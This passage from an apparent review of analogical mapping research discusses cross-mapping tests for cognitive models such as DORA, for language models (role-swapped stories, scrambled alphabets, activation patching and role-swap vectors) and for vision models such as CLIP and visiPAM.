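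The test is good evidence that DORA can match predicates with different numbers of arguments when the right features overlap. To find out whether its learning produces that overlap, researchers would have to take both predicates from its memory. The simulation of Nelson and Benedict's study did this, but both sides contained "more-size", so the match was easier than one between "bigger" and a separately learned "big" would be.

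### Adding a cross-mapping

Object 3 is equally similar to both candidates, so its features neither help nor mislead. This makes the test a neutral item, to which a researcher could add lookalikes. Suppose that the first description is always bigger(square, circle), and the second has one of four forms:

| Second description | Relational match | Feature match | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| big(square) | Square | Square | Consistent |
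| small(circle) | Circle | Circle | Consistent |
| big(circle) | Square | Circle | Cross-mapped |
| small(square) | Circle | Square | Cross-mapped |

As usual, a pure feature matcher gets only the consistent items right. A mapper that always picks the first argument gets half the items of each kind right.

A mapper that obeys the n-ary restriction could produce the same scores as a pure feature matcher. If it can compare objects but can't match "big" with "bigger", it can only map the objects by their resemblance. The representation might still encode the roles, so a researcher who sees these scores should check that the mapper can match relations with different numbers of arguments.

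DORA should pass, because a lookalike in the wrong role is inhibited in the same way as in an ordinary cross-mapping. People may find these items difficult, because a single one-place predicate has very little relational structure to compete with a resemblance. Gentner and Kurtz (2006) point out that a rich object match can dominate when the relational structure is shallow, as in the metaphor "The road is a silvery ribbon".

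### Rewriting a description before matching

Defenders of structure mapping can keep the restriction and change how the relations are described. This is called re-representation, and later models built on structure-mapping theory include it. For example, buying a book and taking a book don't match as they stand. But if buying is described as paying for something and so obtaining it, and taking as picking something up and so obtaining it, the two descriptions share OBTAIN.

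The same approach works for Susan if "big" means "bigger than a typical person":

- BIG(Susan) becomes GREATER(SIZE(Susan), SIZE(typical person)).
- BIGGER(Sam, Larry) becomes GREATER(SIZE(Sam), SIZE(Larry)).

An ordinary mapper can now pair Susan with Sam. SMALL(Joyce) would put Joyce in the second place, so the mapper would correctly pair her with Larry. This solution improves on the simulations with LISA and DORA because it explains why "big" resembles one role of "bigger", whereas the modellers simply gave the two a shared feature.

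Rewriting might not be needed often. Yan, Forbus and Gentner (2003), in *A theory of rerepresentation in analogical matching*, argue that people's internal descriptions, including those retrieved from memory, follow quite uniform conventions. For example, when someone watches a cat stretch, the details of the description may change, but its conventions stay the same. If they are right, many descriptions would already have compatible forms.

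The harder problem is deciding when to rewrite and what to produce. Hummel and Holyoak objected that it was unclear how such a process would work, and their own example illustrates the difficulty. Rewriting "tall" and "short" in the same way as "big" gives

- GREATER(HEIGHT(Abe), HEIGHT(typical person))
- GREATER(HEIGHT(typical person), HEIGHT(Bill))

The other situation contains only GREATER(HEIGHT(Chris), HEIGHT(Dean)). Under one-to-one correspondence, only one of the two propositions can match it, so the mapper can pair Abe with Chris or Bill with Dean, but not both. To get both pairs, the system would first have to infer that Abe is taller than Bill. There is little reason to make this inference unless the proposition to be matched is already given. The inference could also be false, for example if Abe is tall for a child and Bill is short for a basketball player.

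Kandaswamy, Forbus and Gentner partly answer the question of what to rewrite. Their model forms interim generalisations, which are temporary summaries in working memory of what recent examples had in common. These direct attention to relations that were useful in earlier comparisons, which should help more with a series of similar problems than with a single unfamiliar one.

Hummel and Holyoak also doubted that people break words down into simpler concepts before comparing them. "John lifted the hammer" means much the same as "John caused the hammer to rise", but the two sentences have different structures. They suggested that a mapper free of the n-ary restriction might match the two without expanding "lifted" first, but left simulating this for future work.

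### How role-by-role matching can go wrong

Matching by roles avoids the need for a rewriting rule, but it allows the roles of one relation to match roles in two different relations. The n-ary restriction prevents this because relations can match only as a whole.

Suppose Abe is taller than Bill in one situation. In the other, Chris is taller than Dean, and Eve is taller than Frank. Pairing Abe with Chris and Bill with Frank matches every role, but we don't know from the second situation whether Chris is taller than Frank. DORA's units for whole propositions discourage this error by linking the two roles. A one-place predicate has no second role to link to, so the same pairing would be possible if the first description were only tall(Abe) and short(Bill). The pairing might not be wrong in that case, since the description doesn't compare Abe with Bill.

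*Indirect Analogical Mapping* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1992) reports a mild case of roles matching across relations in an earlier model. In one situation, a dog bites a man. In the other, a boy pets a cat and the cat sits on the boy. Biting should match sitting, because in both an animal does something to a human. The model paired the objects almost perfectly, with connections of 0.99 from dog to cat and from man to boy. But the dog as biter was connected both to the cat as sitter, at 0.66, and to the cat as the one being petted, at 0.27, which is a role in a different relation.

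The same cat fills both roles, so the stray connection wasn't visible in the objects' scores. Researchers should therefore record which roles a mapper matches as well as which objects. The main tests of DORA couldn't detect this kind of error because they contained only one learned relation, so a role had no other relation to match.

A better item would use the ordering of Abe, Bill and Charles in one situation and two separate top-to-bottom arrays in the other. Either array is an acceptable match if all three people map to it. A mapper that pairs Abe with the top of one array and Charles with the bottom of the other has matched their roles but not preserved the ordering.

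## Applying the tests to language models

A researcher can look at one of DORA's units and see that it represents "taller", but a language model has no such unit. It turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, in which any information about who did what is mixed with everything else the model has encoded. Researchers can still ask the model for correspondences and score its answers, or measure and change its internal activity as it processes text.

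### Stories with swapped roles

A behavioural test can use two short stories with the same characters in opposite roles. For example, one story begins "The baker lent the gardener a ladder" and the other begins "The gardener lent the baker a kettle". In both, the borrower breaks the item and the lender demands a new one. The researcher asks the model who in the second story plays the same role as the baker in the first. The relational match is the gardener, and the feature match is the baker.

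This pair isn't enough, because the lender comes first in both stories. A model that pairs whoever comes first with whoever comes first would get it right. Varying the names and the word order separately removes that shortcut:

| Opening of the second story | Right answer | Model that matches names | Model that matches whoever comes first | Model that avoids the same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener lent the baker a kettle | Gardener | Wrong | Right | Right |
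| The baker was lent a kettle by the gardener | Gardener | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The baker lent the gardener a kettle | Baker | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The gardener was lent a kettle by the baker | Baker | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each shortcut works on half of the items. A shortcut that checks for the word "by" would still work on all of them, because "by" always signals that the lender comes second. Denning and colleagues addressed this problem by writing every event in 12 sentence structures, including ones like "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They also chose events that either character could plausibly have caused. This matters for the cat and the mouse because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of cats chasing mice might misinterpret a story in which the mouse chases the cat.

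As with people, the researcher should state the rule and give a practice item, because "the baker" is a sensible answer to a vague question. It also helps to ask who lent the kettle. If the model answers this correctly but still pairs baker with baker, it processed the story correctly and the error arose later.

The companion tests need only small changes. Invented names such as "the dax" and "the fep" can stand for novel objects, and they can swap roles like any others. Replacing "lent" with "rented out" in one story tests relations that are similar but not identical. To test relations with different numbers of arguments, the researcher could write in one text that the baker is taller than the gardener and in the other that the nurse is short. The nurse should then map to the gardener. To imitate the rich objects that misled preschoolers, the researcher could give both bakers red hair, a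 limp and a parrot.

### Mapping words to symbols

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models rows that pair words with symbols. In one item, "dog" goes with X, "puppy" with x and "cat" with Y, and the task is to find what goes with "kitten". The answer is y, because the young animal gets the lower-case letter. Words and symbols have no relevant features in common, so matching by resemblance doesn't help.

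The researchers tested 194 students at Brown University, most of them undergraduates, and seven models. Only GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B did well enough for a detailed comparison. People saw the right answer after each of their four questions, and the models' prompts included the earlier questions with their answers. On the standard items, none of the three models scored significantly below people.

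That result is less impressive than it looks. When the researchers removed the words and left only the symbols, people and GPT-4 still gave the expected answer about 90% of the time, and Claude 3 about 80%. A person or model could therefore do well on the standard items without using the meanings of the words.

A harder version prevented this by showing only one complete pair. For example, "torso" goes with V, "shirt" with V # V and "head" with M, among other rows, and the question is what goes with "hat". The answer is M # M, which a solver who looked only at the symbols would find about a quarter of the time. People and Claude 3 answered about 70% of these items correctly, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B answered about 35% correctly. So Claude 3 was clearly using the relation between the words, but the other two models did little better than a solver using only the symbols. Only 15 people took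 this version, so the human figure is rough.

Presentation also affected the models more than it affected people. Shuffling the rows lowered the scores of all three models but not those of people. Adding an irrelevant row lowered scores by roughly 25 percentage points for both people and models. But when unrelated words such as "banana" and "fireplace" replaced the meaningful ones, people scored only about 15 points lower than on the standard items, while Claude 3 scored about 50 points lower and GPT-4 about 60. People apparently noticed that the words were useless and relied on the symbols instead.

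In a second experiment, the symbols depended on properties of each word, such as how many legs an animal has and whether it is a mammal. Claude 3 did about as well as people in all four conditions. GPT-4 fell behind when it had to produce a particular number of symbols, and it also miscounted in a simpler check that required no analogy.

None of these items is a cross-mapping, because no object resembles another in a different role. The rows state most of the correspondences and require an inference from them, so the items are closer to the tests with objects that share no features. The effect of row order is still relevant, because a model that relies on the order of the text could pass or fail a role-swapped story for reasons unrelated to roles. All the models in the study are now old, and their scores are little evidence of how current models would perform.

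### Tempting wrong answers in science and stories

Other tests include wrong answers that are easy to confuse with the right one. *Beneath Surface Similarity* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCAR, a benchmark built from 400 scientific analogies in 13 fields, in which the task is to find the structure that two systems share. Language models of the time struggled with it, but they improved when given background knowledge and reasoning step by step. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) describes SCAR's wrong answers as semantically confusable and reports that GPT-4 often chose structurally incorrect ones.

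A wrong answer can be easy to confuse with the right one without being a feature match. Suppose a model has to find the sun's counterpart in the atom. It might choose "proton" because that is close in meaning to the right answer, "nucleus", or "glowing sphere" because that resembles the sun. A cross-mapping encourages only the second kind of error. Choosing "proton" might just reflect a poor grasp of physics.

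Stories can set resemblance against structure more directly. A researcher can offer one story with the same topic as the original but a different plot, and another with the same plot but a different topic. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* that in earlier studies, language models matched human performance when the analogous story was also similar on the surface. When it wasn't, they often scored below chance, apparently because something was drawing them to the wrong answer.

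Khojasteh and colleagues tried to help by separating representation from mapping. Their system, YARN, works as follows:

1. A language model splits each story into events, such as "Johnny had too many projects", and puts them in order of time.
2. The language model describes each event more abstractly. Johnny's projects become "tasks workload", with the function of a "struggle" and a place in the plot as the "main event". It also summarises groups of events.
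3. A separate mapper scores every possible pair of events and combines the pairs into a one-to-one mapping. Johnny's workload can then match the end of a relationship in another story, because both are struggles.
4. The system chooses the story whose mapping has the highest score.

The abstractions consistently improved performance, and the system did as well as or better than language models that answered directly. However, it would need changes before it could be given a cross-mapping test, because its abstractions leave out names and it pairs events instead of characters. If "the baker lent the gardener a ladder" and "the gardener lent the baker a kettle" both become "property loan", the mapper can pair the two loans correctly without recording who lent anything to whom. The descriptions would have to keep the participants, for example as "lender: baker" and "borrower: gardener". A pass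 would then show that the language model can state the roles when asked, since the mapper would do the pairing.

Analogies between distant subjects are still difficult for some current models. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) ask for mappings from real objects or physical phenomena to changes in an abstract grid. People solve the tasks reliably, but a range of language models do distinctly worse. A grid looks little like a physical object, though, so the difficulty is in finding the relation rather than in resisting a misleading surface resemblance.

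### The dispute over invented alphabets

The best-known argument about analogy in language models concerns strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should lmn change to? Most people answer lmo. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on these and several other kinds of problem. GPT-3 matched or exceeded typical human performance on most of the tasks, and they concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

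Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was reciting familiar material, since the alphabet appears in order in a great deal of text. In *Response* (2023), they put the letters in a new order. One of their alphabets begins

x y l k w b f z t n j

In this alphabet, if x y l k changes to x y l w, then f z t n should change to f z t j, because w follows k and j follows n. They reasoned that the order of the alphabet shouldn't affect a system with a general ability. They also used strings that skip letters. As a control, they included the ordinary alphabet with the same "fictional alphabet" instruction, to separate the effect of the new order from the effect of the unusual wording.

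Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell raised the same objection. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, which presented evidence that language models could also solve the new versions. They argued that a model might fail because it lacks some other skill. Musker and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 counted badly supports this argument.

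Later that year, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several scrambled alphabets and on one made of symbols. They first checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one. The models mostly could, so they understood what "next" meant in the new alphabets. But the models did substantially worse on the analogies as the alphabets became less familiar, while people's performance remained stable. The check doesn't completely answer Webb, Holyoak and Lu, because finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track of several letters at once.

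The critics were right that the early GPT models were fragile, but the best newer models can handle an unfamiliar alphabet, which largely settles the practical side of the argument. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models problems in a scrambled alphabet, with 1,200 problems for each model and setting. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort solved 99.17% of the problems with one interval size and 97.33% of those with the other. Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3 followed in that order. Several models still had trouble with problems that required repairing a faulty sequence.

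The letter problems mainly test whether a model can apply a familiar relation, "comes next", in an unfamiliar order. They could also set resemblance against roles, though they usually don't. In the alphabet above, suppose again that x y l k changes to x y l w, and ask what k w b f should change to. The letter k is last in the first string but first in the second. A solver who follows roles changes the last letter and answers k w b z, while one who follows the letter k changes the first and answers w w b f. The instructions would have to rule out other legitimate answers, such as k w b w, which replaces the last letter with w. Petersen and colleagues point out that such literal rules are also valid solutions to ordinary letter problems.

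### Memorised answers, wording and written reasoning

Hodel and West's worry applies to any published test. Gentner and Toupin's story about the jealous cat has been in print since the 1980s, so a model may have been trained on both the story and a discussion of who plays which part. This overlap between test material and training data is called contamination. Researchers can reduce it by writing new stories, but a new story on an old template may still be familiar in ways that affect the result. A useful control is to give the model the second story and the question without the first story. Its answers should then be at chance, and if they aren't, something in the wording reveals the answer.

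Unusual answers can also help to rule out copying, though not conclusively. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six models 846 word analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. More than half of the models' distinct answers were ones that no person had given. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against copying, but an answer that one group of people did not give could still be in the training text. People rated 1,869 of the answers that no person had given, and 217 scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem. On average, people rated GPT-5-mini's answers 0.18 points higher than human ones on a seven-point scale, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers.

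Liu and colleagues used four wordings of each problem and repeated each one ten times. A cross-mapping test should also use several wordings and repeat each one. The researcher should choose the wordings before seeing the results, because picking whichever one gives the highest score would overstate the model's ability. Different wordings of the same story pair don't count as independent items.

Donvito and Lieto treat sensitivity to wording as evidence that language models don't follow one-to-one correspondence or parallel connectivity. If a model maps by structure, they argue, superficial changes to the prompt shouldn't alter its mapping. Their suspicion is reasonable, but people's answers also change with how the task is set, as adults' answers did in Markman and Gentner's experiments. To show that a model's mapping itself is unstable, a researcher would need to change the wording while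 keeping the task equally clear.

A model that reasons in writing might state, before answering, that the baker is the lender in the first story and the gardener is the lender in the second. People used to write this kind of role list for the Structure-Mapping Engine, and once the model has written one, matching "lender" with "lender" is easy. The answer is legitimate and shows that the model can extract roles from text, but it doesn't show that the representation the model formed while reading the stories would have supported the mapping without the list.

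The effect of written reasoning varies. Claude 3 gained little from it on Musker and colleagues' tasks, whereas GPT-5.4's scores on the scrambled alphabet depended on how much reasoning effort Long and colleagues allowed. Researchers should therefore run each item both with reasoning and with an immediate one-word answer. If a model passes only with reasoning, it may be building the relational description as it writes. Even an immediate answer comes after many layers of processing, so researchers have to look inside the model to learn what it had encoded by the end of the story.

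### Changing the activity inside a model

Activation patching tests whether a particular piece of a model's internal activity affects its answer. In its usual form:

1. The researcher gives the model one text and saves the list of numbers at a chosen word and layer.
2. The model processes another text. At a chosen point, the researcher replaces its activity with the saved numbers.
3. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
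4. The researcher checks whether the answer has changed.

A more common method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from the model's activity. A probe can show that the information is present, but the model might not use it. Patching shows that the activity can influence the answer, although it may push the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used patching to investigate why models fail on analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They first removed every item whose facts the model didn't know, and every item it could answer without the first pair or without its second member, since "1984" alone may suggest "Orwell".

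They then tried to correct the model's errors. First they replaced the prompt's opening pair with one that had the same relation and had led to a right answer elsewhere. If the model still failed, they copied its activity at the second item, here "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy.

| Errors corrected | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
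| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By patching, out of those that remained | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| By either method | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

Only the middle row comes from patching. It suggests that the models had sometimes extracted the relation from the first pair but had not carried it over to the second. The percentages are probably somewhat high, because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. The errors also came from only three relations, "official language of", "author of" and "composer of".

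These analogies don't place similar items in different roles, so they test whether a model can apply a relation but not whether it can ignore a misleading similarity. A closer test of cross-mapping would be "grandmother is to mother as mother is to", where "mother" changes from the younger role to the older one and the relational answer is "daughter". Patching could then show whether errors on such items arise because the activity at the second "mother" still represents the younger role.

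Lee and colleagues also used stories. Each question offered an analogous story and a distractor that shared many nouns with the original. They asked every question twice, switching the order of the options the second time, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed randomly would therefore score 25% on average, and one that always chose the first option would score 0%.

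A probe of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B distinguished whether the original story was paired with the analogous story or with the distractor, with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model separating analogy from shared vocabulary. But in these materials, the distractor always shares many words with the original and the analogous story shares few, so a probe that detected only word overlap could also succeed. Role-swapped stories would remove this ambiguity, because the right and wrong matches would involve the same words.

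They also measured how well two stories line up inside the model. For each token in one story, they found the token in the other with the most similar activity, and they counted a pair if each was the other's best match. The score is

M = mutual best matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

When the model chose correctly, the original story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When it chose wrongly, the original aligned better with the distractor in most layers. This is good evidence that internal alignment is associated with success, but M counts matches whether or not they are right. In a role-swapped story, pairing baker with baker would raise M just as much as pairing baker with gardener, so a researcher would need to record which tokens matched to tell the two apart.

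### Separating names from roles

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides more direct evidence about roles. The study tested 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. The models read two facts, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and answered questions about the family. The 14 kinds of problem also included orderings, biological interactions and equivalence. The larger models usually answered correctly and did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

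To find out how a model stores these facts, Qin and colleagues gave it a second text with the same structure, in which Daisy, Eve and Fiona were the three generations. They then replaced the model's activity at the first "Beth" in the first text with its activity at "Eve". If the model stores "has mother Daisy" as a property of Eve, it should now name Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it behaved as if Eve's mother were Alice and her daughter were Carol, so Eve's name had taken Beth's place in the first family. The result was similar for every kind of problem, in every model that could solve it.

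Their next experiment suggests a simple formula for the activity at a name:

activity(name, role) ≈ N(name) + R(role)

N depends only on who the person is, and R only on their place in the structure. If the same person appears in two roles in two texts, subtracting one activity from the other cancels N and leaves

R(role 2) − R(role 1)

Qin and colleagues calculated what they call the role-swap vector from one set of names. They then added it to the model's activity for one person in a new text and subtracted it from the activity for another. In most models and kinds of problem, the model then answered as if those two people had swapped roles. So the code for a role worked with names that weren't used to calculate it, as a cross-mapping requires.

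The formula also shows how a researcher could miss the roles. In a text about the cat and the mouse, averaging the activity at the two names would give the same result whichever animal was chasing, as with an unordered set of concepts. This may partly explain why Denning and colleagues found so little role information in whole-sentence representations. Classifiers that used the activity of hidden units mostly scored below 60%, against 50% for guessing. In BERT, the only model whose attention heads they examined, a classifier reached 79% with the best head, in which verbs attended more to whoever performed the action. Their main analyses used one token per sentence, and averaging over all the tokens led to much the same conclusions.

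Even at the level of single names, a mapper could still choose the lookalike. Suppose the N vectors for different animals are at right angles to one another and to the R vectors, as are the R vectors for the two roles. Let n be the squared length of each N vector and r that of each R vector. Comparing the two chases by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives

relational match = r + r = 2r

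feature match = n + n = 2n

Without extra weight on the role part, the mapper follows roles only if r is larger than n. Otherwise α, the weight on relations, must exceed n/(n + r), which is 0.8 if n is four times r. A model could therefore separate names from roles perfectly and still fail a cross-mapping if the mapper compared its activity without adjusting the weights. Measuring n and r would show how much extra weight the role part needs.

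Qin and colleagues' experiments come closer to a cross-mapping than the other studies because they swap the roles while keeping the names. But each question concerns a single situation, so the model never has to find correspondences between two. The role-swap vector also came from texts with the same structure as the text it altered. It is not yet known whether the model represents "lender" the same way in a story about a kettle as in one about a library.

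They also edited a model's stored activity so that it still named Beth as Alice's daughter but gave Daisy as Beth's mother. The model evidently uses separate records to answer a question and its reverse. A cross-mapping test should therefore check correspondences in both directions, by asking the model which character in the second story corresponds to the baker in the first, and which character in the first corresponds to the gardener in the second.

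A researcher could combine the two approaches by giving a model the stories about the ladder and the kettle and applying a role-swap vector to the characters in the second story. If the model maps by role, its choice for the baker's counterpart in the other story should change from the gardener to the baker, even though the text hasn't changed, and so should its answer to who lent the kettle. If only the answer about the kettle changes, the model has encoded the roles but isn't using them to find the correspondence. As a control, the researcher should add and subtract a random vector of the same length, which shouldn't systematically reverse either answer.

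## Applying the tests to vision models

Before a vision model can map the cat in a picture of a cat chasing a mouse, it has to find the two animals and work out which one is chasing the other, without the verb and word order that a sentence would provide. It can therefore fail a cross-mapping test at this earlier step, before it attempts any mapping.

Researchers can test image representations by comparing two whole images, each encoded as a single vector. They can also divide each image into parts and have a mapper match parts across the two, or show both images to a multimodal model (a language model that accepts pictures) and ask which object in one corresponds to a given object in the other. Comparing whole images, like comparing Plate's vectors for events, does not show which objects correspond, but it can show whether the vectors encode relations at all.

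### Comparing whole images

A row of matches at successive stages of burning is like a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening. Common measures of image similarity miss this and prefer another picture of matches. Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Visual Similarity*, trained a model called relsim to find such likenesses:

1. They trained a classifier on about 12,000 hand-labelled images to recognise pictures with a pattern that could carry over to other pictures. It selected about 114,000 images from a huge web collection.
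2. They gathered 532 groups of images that share a pattern. A model wrote one caption per group that names no objects, such as "transformation of {subject} over time", and people checked it. A captioning model trained on these groups then captioned all 114,000 images.
3. Relsim learned to give each image a vector close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions.

The test of relsim used 1,000 images as queries and retrieved the most similar image to each from a pool of about 28,000. GPT-4o then scored each pair from 0 to 10 on how well the two images shared an underlying logic.

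| Measure | Basis | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Low-level visual features | 4.56 |
| DINO | Features learned from images alone | 5.14 |
| CLIP | Features learned from images and their captions | 5.91 |
| relsim | Captions that name no objects | 6.77 |

People also compared relsim's choices with those of each other method, and could call a tie. They preferred relsim's in 42.5% to 60.7% of cases, depending on the method. This supports GPT-4o's verdict, though at the lower end relsim fell short of a majority. CLIP and DINO improved when Nguyen and colleagues trained them on the same captions, but still scored below relsim.

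The best matches in this test look different from the query, and the collection may also include pictures that resemble the query only in appearance. But the test doesn't require any item to contain a lookalike in the wrong role. Relsim's training might even make Relsim less likely to record who fills which role, because "{animal} chasing {animal}" describes both a cat chasing a mouse and a mouse chasing a cat.

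Subtracting one image vector from another is not a promising way to recover relations either. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tested this method on word analogies, representing each concept by the average vector of its pictures. For every vision model, the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts less than 45% of the time, compared with more than 75% for every text model.

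### Captions with swapped roles

CLIP represents captions as vectors too, so researchers can test whether it matches each picture to the right caption when the captions differ only in which noun fills which role. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) gives the example "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people". Each set in the Winoground benchmark has two pictures and two captions, although not every set swaps roles. A model passes a set only if both correct picture-caption pairs score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one set in six (2! × 2!/4!).

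In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), CLIP passed 8.75% of the sets, and two versions of a newer model, SigLIP 2, passed 10.75% and 13.25%. All three did worse than guessing. Both captions mention the same things, so there is no lookalike to choose, and the below-chance scores don't suggest feature matching as they would in an ordinary cross-mapping.

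A little algebra suggests another reason. Let m be the average of the two caption vectors, so that the captions are m + d and m − d, and let p and q be the vectors of the pictures that belong with them. Choosing the right picture for both captions requires

(p − q)·d > |(p − q)·m|

The information about roles is in d, and it has to outweigh any difference in how well the two pictures match the content the captions share. If one photograph shows people and leaves more clearly, it can score higher for both captions. CLIP's results fit this explanation. It chose the right caption for both pictures in 31.25% of the sets, but the right picture for both captions in only 11%, when guessing gives 25% on each. *Where Compositionality Hides* also describes pairs, including the one about leaves, in which a model chose the captions correctly but not the pictures. Erasing the captions' average corrected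 these errors.

*Test-Time Matching* (2025) changes the scoring instead. It compares complete pairings, so the correct one wins if

s(picture 1, caption 1) + s(picture 2, caption 2) > s(picture 1, caption 2) + s(picture 2, caption 1)

With vectors, m cancels out of this comparison. GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% to 91.38% on Winoground when the scoring assumed one-to-one correspondence, with each caption belonging to one picture. That is above the human estimate of 85.5%, but the comparison with people is not quite fair, because the human estimate comes from the original scoring and random guessing passes the new version half the time. The gain still shows how much a mapper can contribute.

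Swapped captions can also contain clues that make the pictures unnecessary. *BEiTScore* (2026) includes a prompt for generating them that turns a woman holding a book into a book holding a woman, which a model could reject from the text alone. Swapping does remove caption length as a shortcut. On the SugarCrepe benchmark, a rule based only on caption length is 98.8% accurate when the wrong caption adds an object, but 52.4% accurate when it swaps two objects.

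### Mapping the parts of one image to another

In *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping*, Webb, Fu and colleagues (2022) applied Lu and colleagues' mapper to images instead of words. Their model, visiPAM, represents each part of an animal or vehicle as a node. A network trained on photographs, but not on analogies, supplies a vector for how the part looks. The edges between nodes represent the parts' relative positions.

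In the main test, visiPAM received two photographs of cats or two of horses, with the positions of ten body parts marked in each, and had to match the parts between the photographs. The researchers also tested it on pairs of vehicles and on cats paired with horses.

| Accuracy | Same animal | Same kind of vehicle | Cat and horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| visiPAM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| Appearance only | 55.5% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
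| Spatial relations only | 47.8% | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| Guessing | 10% | 26% | 20% |

An earlier network had scored 46.6% on the animals after training on 37,330 similar problems, whereas visiPAM had no training on the task. The result is impressive as a demonstration of mapping, but it provides little evidence about learned relations. VisiPAM learned only the appearance of the parts, and their spatial relations came from marked positions. In these pictures one head usually looks like another, so most items are consistent ones, where appearance helps.

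visiPAM commonly confused left and right feet. A horse's left and right feet look nearly the same, and which one is further left in the picture depends on the way the horse is facing. Relations in a flat image can therefore lead the model to the wrong foot. Planes, which appear from many angles, were especially difficult, with an accuracy of 42.5%.

Webb and colleagues then compared visiPAM with people on pairs of three-dimensional objects, such as a chair and a horse. People saw two markers on one object and placed matching markers on the other. Their placements averaged 20 pixels from the mean human placement and visiPAM's averaged 29, on objects about 213 pixels tall. VisiPAM's placements tended to be furthest from the human mean on the items where people disagreed most (r = 0.64). Some people mapped the back of a chair to the horse's back and others to its head, so a chair and a horse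 wouldn't make a good cross-mapping unless the instructions specified which relation mattered. VisiPAM had an advantage, since it received the objects' three-dimensional shapes while people saw flat pictures.

Ichien, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy*, made analogy problems from pictures of car parts. One problem shows a sedan, the sedan's door and an SUV. The choices for completing the analogy are the SUV's door, another region of the SUV, the sedan's door and another region of the sedan. The sedan's door is a lookalike, but it is wrong because it comes from the wrong car, not because it plays a different role.

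People were right 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that had not been trained on analogies also scored 61%. It had learned to label the parts of cars, and it then compared each part with its whole car. Two networks trained on analogy problems, a Relation Network and a Siamese Network, scored 56% and 38%. The exact tie between people and the part-based model is partly luck or tuning, because the researchers chose the image size that gave the model its best results.

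As a simple control, they then removed the pictures of whole cars and ran the models again. Without the cars there is no relation to use, so a model that reasons by analogy should do no better than guess. The part-based model and the Siamese Network did fall to chance, but the Relation Network, which had come within five points of human accuracy, gave exactly the same answers as before. It had learned to pick the option that looked most like the sedan's door without being identical to it.

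In a second experiment, people and models marked corresponding places on two cars. When the cars faced the same way, the part-based model's markers were 17 to 20 pixels from the average human placement, depending on the size of the image patches it compared. The Relation Network's markers were 37 to 61 pixels away.

Later work has extended mapping to whole rooms. *Learning 3D Scene Analogies with Neural Contextual Scene Maps* (2025) maps regions of one three-dimensional scene to regions with a similar context in another, including between simulated rooms and scans of real ones. The method also uses the type of object in each place, so a strict test would need similar furniture in different roles.

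### Networks that separate objects first

Object-centred networks divide an image into objects before comparing them, which should make relations easier to learn. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, compared six of these networks with ResNet-50, a standard image network. They trained each network on shapes drawn in one style and tested it on 13 others, such as filled shapes, arrows and coloured outlines. Guessing gives 50% on every task.

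| Task | ResNet-50, new styles | Best object-centred network, new styles |
|---|---|---|
| Find the identical shape | 65.1% | 86.4% |
| Judge whether two shapes are the same | 68.9% | 79.8% |
| Judge whether two pairs show the same relation | 66.3% | 72.3% |
| Find the pair with the same relation | 62.6% | 70.7% |

ResNet-50 scored between 93% and 99% on new images in the style it was trained on, so it had learned each task, but what it learned did not transfer well to other styles. Separating the objects helped most when a network only had to match one shape to another. Even after training on nine styles, the networks generalised better on that task than on those that compare relations.

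Puebla and Bowers also tested Webb, Sinha and Cohen's network with an external memory, which had done very well with withheld images. It couldn't learn Puebla and Bowers's same-different task. They concluded that its earlier success came from a shortcut that worked with the original images, not from an abstract rule. This weakens the case for its design as a general solution to novel objects.

"Same" and "different" are symmetric relations, so these tasks can't show whether a network binds objects to roles. They do show that a network may not be able to apply a relation it learned from one set of shapes to another set. Such a network would fail a cross-mapping test with new shapes even if it bound objects to roles correctly.

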